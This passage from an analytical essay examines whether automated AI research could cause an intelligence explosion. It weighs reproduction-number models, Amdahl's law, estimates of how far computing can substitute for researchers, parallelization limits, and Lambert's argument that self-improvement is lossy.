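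When the reproduction number is above 1, small improvements lead to larger ones in later rounds, and when it is below 1, their effects fade. Suppose the boost is always 6 and the difficulty is 2 / (limit − current capability), with a limit of 1. At the start, when capability is 0, the reproduction number is 6 / 2 = 3. It falls to 1 when capability reaches 0.67 and to 0.6 when capability reaches 0.8, so by then the explosion has ended. If someone then invents an architecture that raises the limit to 2, the reproduction number rises to 3.6 and another explosion can begin.

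The numbers here are invented, and so are most of Burtsev's, because nobody has measured the quantities involved. But the model shows that a real explosion could be temporary. It also shows that fast progress is poor evidence of an explosion, because more money or chips can speed up research without changing the reproduction number.

Burtsev also shows that companies could set off an explosion together when none could do so alone. If each improvement at either of two companies leads to 0.7 further improvements there and 0.5 at the other, neither company's own loop is self-sustaining, but each improvement leads to 1.2 others in total, which is enough to sustain growth.

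The equations in Burtsev's model don't cover how new architectures are invented. If automated researchers can invent them, one explosion could lead into the next, but if only people can, each explosion would be followed by a wait until someone invents a new architecture.

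## What happens if one part of research cannot be automated or sped up

An intelligence explosion happens most easily when AI does every part of the research. If the distinct-capacity view is right about even one part, such as setting direction, people will have to keep doing that part at human speed while AI does the rest.

### How the slowest part limits the whole

Computer engineers have the same problem when they can speed up only some of a program. They calculate the result with Amdahl's law. If a share s of the work stays at its old speed and the rest becomes k times faster, then

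overall speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

A project might need 100 hours of human work, including 5 hours of setting direction that AI cannot do. If AI does the other 95 hours' work ten times faster, the project takes 5 + 9.5 = 14.5 hours, which is 6.9 times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI would leave the 5 hours of human work, so the speed-up can never exceed 20 times.

For 9.5 of those 14.5 hours, people are waiting for the AI and could direct other projects. With enough AI systems to carry out the work, someone could direct 20 projects in 100 hours. By spending all their time on directing, people can therefore produce 20 times as much research without infinitely fast AI. But each project still takes 14.5 hours, so a series of projects that build on one another is only 6.9 times as fast.

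A company could also let AI direct the research, even if it does so badly, and make up for it with more experiments. Suppose that projects directed by AI take three times as much work because so many experiments produce nothing useful. At ten times human speed, such a project takes 3 × 95 / 10 = 28.5 hours, about twice as long as with human direction. At a hundred times human speed, it takes about 3 hours, compared with about 6 with human direction. Both take equally long at 38 times human speed. So if poor research taste only wastes experiments, it stops being a bottleneck once experiments are fast and cheap enough. But more experiments don't help if the AI misjudges which results to trust, or if the project needs an idea that the AI would never try.

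The ceiling also rises if the human share of the work shrinks, from 20 times at 5% to 40 times at 2.5%. In Tadepalli's model, AI never automates all research, but an explosion can still happen if the remaining share shrinks fast enough. A bottleneck that people could remove by themselves in five years would last less than nine months at 6.9 times the pace. But if the distinct-capacity view is right, the human share stops shrinking once only the work that needs the missing ability is left, and the ceiling stays where it is until people find a new approach.

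### How easily one input can replace another

Amdahl's law treats research as needing its inputs in fixed proportions, so that every project takes exactly 5 hours of direction. Real research is more flexible. A careful researcher may need fewer experiments, and someone with plenty of computing can think less about each one. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing, a company that wants the same research at the lowest cost will use σ% more computing per researcher.

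The usual formula, with C for computing, L for labour and γ for the weight on computing, is

research effort = (γ × C^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one eventually sets a limit. At exactly 1 the formula becomes C^γ × L^(1−γ), the form Kwa used for code and other work. With equal weights and a fixed amount of computing, extra researchers have the following effect:

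| σ | Research effort with 1,000 times the researchers | With unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 266 times | No limit |
| 1 | 32 times | No limit |
| 0.83 | 10 times | 29 times |
| 0.5 | Just under 2 times | 2 times |
| 0 | No change | No change |

Even complements can leave room for a large speed-up. In the row for 0.83, research could become up to 29 times as fast, which would still be an explosion even though it eventually stopped.

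Tadepalli applies the same idea to the tasks within research. If people must do a share s of the tasks and AI labour is unlimited, research effort can reach at most

(1/s)^(1/(1−σ))

times what the people could manage alone. With s at 5% and σ at 0, this gives Amdahl's ceiling of 20. With σ at 0.5 it gives 400, and with Tadepalli's central value of 0.61 it gives about 2,200. The 0.61 comes from a model of AI and the whole economy, not from measurements of research, and Tadepalli allows for anything from 0 to 0.83. Knowing that people still do 5% of the work therefore says little about the ceiling unless we also know how far other tasks can stand in for theirs.

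Estimates from elsewhere in the economy may not apply to AI research. Epoch AI, quoted in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, notes that inputs in other industries often complement each other, but says it knows of no good estimate of how much experiments and insight do so in AI research.

### Two opposite answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how easily AI companies can substitute computing for staff. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, for a total of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Staff numbers came from a business database, pay from financial statements and job advertisements, and the price of computing from the cost of renting chips. They looked at how companies changed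 their mix of computing and staff as the relative price of the two changed.

The first specification counts computing in arithmetic operations. Computing became much cheaper relative to pay, yet its share of spending rose, so companies must have shifted heavily towards it. The resulting σ of 2.58 means that when pay doubles relative to the price of computing, companies use about six times as much computing per person. This estimate implies that computing and labour are substitutes, so a shortage of chips need not stop an explosion.

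The second specification counts experiments instead. A new method may have to work at nearly the size of the largest models, and those models have grown enormously. The price of one near-frontier experiment therefore rose faster than researchers' pay, even though each operation became cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, as they would if researchers couldn't substitute for them. The resulting estimate of σ is −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

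So the disagreement comes from what the companies were buying, because the same fall in pay's share of spending looks like substitution if the input was cheaper and like dependence if it was more expensive.

Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had only a press report that OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024 was a third of its spending on training, so they applied that ratio to every company in every year. As a result, the number of frontier experiments never changes in their data, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI's ratio in 2024 was closer to nine to one in favour of experiments. The error matters only if the true ratio changed over the years. The first estimate falls to 1.49 when the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 with a different way of calculating the price of computing, which is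 too close to 1 to tell substitutes from complements.

If σ is above 1, whether progress accelerates depends on r, as in the standard models. If σ is below 1, Whitfill and Wu find that a lasting explosion with a fixed amount of computing power requires ideas to get easier to find as AI improves. They consider this implausible, because human researchers alone could then have caused an explosion. At σ = 1, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* calculates that r shrinks in proportion to labour's share of research spending, which is about a third. Even the highest estimate of r, 1.89 for language models, would fall to about 0.6, too low for progress to accelerate.

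One reply is that better software reduces the compute needed for experiments as well as for automated researchers. This works under the first specification, where experiments stay the same size. If efficiency doubles, a company can run twice as many experiments on the same chips, and neither input holds back the other. The reply fails under the second specification, where experiments have to keep up with the largest models. Those models use up the efficiency gain as they grow, so the number of useful experiments stays the same.

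σ may also change as the workforce grows. In a forum discussion, Whitfill suggests that AI progress could accelerate for a while and then fizzle if σ fell below 1. The opposite problem is that a value below 1 gives absurd results over a large enough range. Imagine an AI company with today's staff whose only computer is a person with an abacus. With equal weights and σ = 0.83, giving that company unlimited modern chips would make its research at most 29 times as fast. Any single value of σ is therefore a poor guide to what a thousandfold increase in researchers would do.

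### An experiment that could decide between them

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 findings inconclusive and describe a better test. A company would randomly assign different numbers of researchers and amounts of computing to its teams, then compare their progress. The two inputs would be substitutes if teams with twice the researchers did nearly as well as teams with twice as much of both, and complements if doubling either one alone achieved little.

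The company would also have to vary the size of the model the teams were trying to improve in order to choose between the two specifications. The second specification is right if a model ten times as large takes ten times as much computing to improve by the same amount. The first is closer to the truth if small experiments work just as well for the larger model.

The full experiment would be expensive, because it ties up researchers and chips that a company could use for its own work. Cunningham and colleagues suggest running it with AI agents in place of human researchers, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing or both. The survey would be far cheaper, but people have misjudged how much AI speeds up their own work, and they may be no better at estimating the effect of more staff or computing.

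Evidence on small experiments is mixed. Josephson reports in *how fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the algorithmic improvements that help most at scale also take the most computing to find and validate. But Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and that more research could improve the extrapolation. In Whitfill and Wu's second specification, a fixed ability to extrapolate makes no difference, but if AI kept getting better at extrapolating, each frontier-sized budget would cover a growing number of useful experiments. So far, models have improved only slowly at predicting the exact scores of even small experiments.

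### Waiting, missing data and crowded research teams

More chips would not remove every delay. The steps of a training run have to happen in order because each one adjusts the parameters left by the step before. *Even after R&D is automated* says more generally that extra computing lets a company run more experiments side by side, but only technical advances such as faster chips shorten each one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that it takes a long time to learn whether an algorithmic change improved a model.

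Companies can use some of the gain in efficiency to shorten training runs. If better methods make training eight times as efficient, a company could cut a 12-week run to 3 weeks and still get a model as good as the old methods would produce with twice the original run's computing. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds workarounds for long training runs plausible, and Chan and colleagues agree that they exist but say it is unclear how far they can go. Shortening runs makes each new model a smaller improvement on the last, so it helps most when efficiency is already rising fast.

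Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace of AI progress. In mathematics and coding, models can learn from their own attempts instead, because a verifier picks out the good ones. Agents can similarly measure the results of many AI experiments, but medicine and management have few such checks. A shortage of data would therefore limit what an explosion delivered more than whether it happened, as in Reed's argument about closed loops.

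*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell 2026), an analysis for Epoch AI, is about dividing up research work. A factory with twice the workers and machines can make at least twice as many goods by doing the same thing twice, but two research teams that do the same work discover only one algorithm. Extra researchers help only if someone can split the problem into different useful pieces and combine the results.

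The standard growth equation allows for some duplicated work, but assumes that each doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion. Trammell replaces this assumption with a limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. If a project needs 30 day-long experiments, each depending on the last, a million agents can't finish it in less than 30 days. Better tools can raise the limit. An accurate simulator might let agents run some of those experiments in parallel, and coordination software already lets one project use more agents.

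The outcome then depends on how quickly such tools improve. If they keep up with the automated workforce, the standard result holds. If they improve more slowly than the workforce but still faster than the technology itself, an explosion happens later and more gradually. If they improve only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may permanently speed up research without making it keep accelerating.

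AI agents can share knowledge easily, so the switch from people to AI may bring a large one-off jump in how many can work together. Trammell claims only that hardly anyone has measured the ceiling, not that it will prevent an explosion. Companies could measure it now by giving larger and larger groups of agents the nanoGPT training problem for a fixed time and seeing when extra agents start to duplicate work. This would cost much less than a test with frontier models.

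### Lossy self-improvement

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks that frictions like these will add up. In *Lossy self-improvement*, a March 2026 essay on Interconnects, he accepts that models are becoming central to AI development but expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight. He says recursive self-improvement (RSI) requires a closed loop that produces a bigger improvement each time and loses no efficiency as it runs, but he expects each round to lose some.

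Part of the loss comes from complexity. Lambert borrows the idea of a "complexity brake" from Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, who argued that the more science learns about intelligence, the harder further progress becomes. Lambert quotes evidence that patents per person peaked in the late nineteenth century, but this is weak support because patent numbers depend on law and business as well as creativity. His examples from model training are better. An agent can lower a single measure of error, but users may not find the model more useful. He says that in the last stages of training, more than 90% of the difficulty lies in the final 1% to 3% of performance, especially in gaining it without making the model worse at something else. He argues that the best researchers make many ideas work together.

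Lambert also doubts that a company can direct ever more agents. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, and some people can use 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 useful tasks a day. He also expects people to keep deciding who gets computing power. An experiment that costs less than a million dollars a day can run without much discussion, but he thinks companies are unlikely to hand billions of dollars' worth of chips to AI systems working alone.

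These bottlenecks may be temporary. Agents can give tasks to other agents, so research need not be limited by how many ideas one person has, although Lambert expects the models to run into the same problem. The agents that Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested in August had to improve several benchmarks at once, and the agents' methods also worked on benchmarks they had never seen. This partly answers the complaint about single measures, though training a frontier model involves far more trade-offs. The growing difficulty of research is already included in r, so it slows the loop but does not necessarily make it fizzle.

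METR's later finding that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled is some evidence against a steady linear trend, but it doesn't refute Lambert, who expected a year or more of rapid progress as researchers used AI to make the easy improvements. Cunningham and colleagues describe how such a spurt could end. If training uses two processes that each take half the computing, and AI can improve only one of them, training would become only twice as efficient even if that process needed no computing at all. Similarly, a program that already uses chips at 50% of their capacity can at most double its speed.

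A rough calculation suggests that recursive self-improvement could not yet sustain itself. For acceleration to continue without more people or chips, each one-point rise in a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Since the launch of coding agents, the figure has been about 9%, though it has been rising. Several inputs are guesses, including how much AI helps researchers, so the gap between 9% and 15% is smaller than the uncertainty.

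Most growth that looks exponential eventually levels off, forming an S-curve. Lambert thinks people are mistaking the start of an S-curve for an explosion. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, agree that frictions usually slow growth long before it becomes infinite, but say nobody knows when that will happen in AI research. Before it slows, the field could make as much progress as it would ordinarily make in a few months, or in several decades.

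### Why people with the same evidence disagree

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, brought together people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society to discuss automated AI research. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, report that participants with strong views mostly fell into two groups. One expected rapid progress to very advanced AI, and the other expected slower progress that would level off much earlier. They often talked past each other because they had different pictures of how research works:

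- In the explosion picture, AI does a growing share of research, and the faster pace soon removes whatever bottlenecks are left.
- In the fizzle picture, AI also does more and more of the research, but the results are too small to keep the loop going.
- In the Amdahl's law picture, some tasks stay with people and limit the pace.
- In the expanding-pie picture, progress keeps creating new kinds of work that AI can't yet do. Research may become very fast, but people remain central to it.

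Each group could explain away evidence that seemed to favour the other. At the time, models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress took this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while people who expected fast progress blamed poor software tools and predicted that models would soon catch up. AI could also automate a growing number of tasks. People who expected fast progress concluded that the remaining tasks would follow sooner. The other group replied that AI was automating the tasks that are easiest to describe and score, so faster progress on them only meant reaching the next bottleneck sooner.

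The disagreement was about how likely an explosion was. Toner and colleagues report broad consensus that one was possible and that governments should prepare. In a pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, forecasters gave an 18% chance that six years of AI progress would happen in two if AI outperformed people on month-long research projects. They therefore thought something would probably hold progress back, even with AI that capable. The study predates most of the 2026 results.

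METR's estimate for Anthropic has the same ambiguity. If a fixed share of research must stay at human speed, a doubling caused by AI means this share is less than about half. It could be 40%, which would cap the speed-up at 2.5 times, or it could be 5% or zero. A higher speed-up would rule out more of the larger shares, but we would have that evidence only after the speed-up had happened.

Other measurements could distinguish the pictures earlier. Toner and colleagues suggest tracking how companies divide their computing power between experiments designed by people and those designed by AI, which would show how much they trust the AI's research taste. They also suggest recording which tasks people still do. If that list kept getting shorter, it would favour the explosion or fizzle pictures. It would favour Amdahl's law if it stopped shrinking, and the expanding pie if it kept gaining new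 kinds of work.
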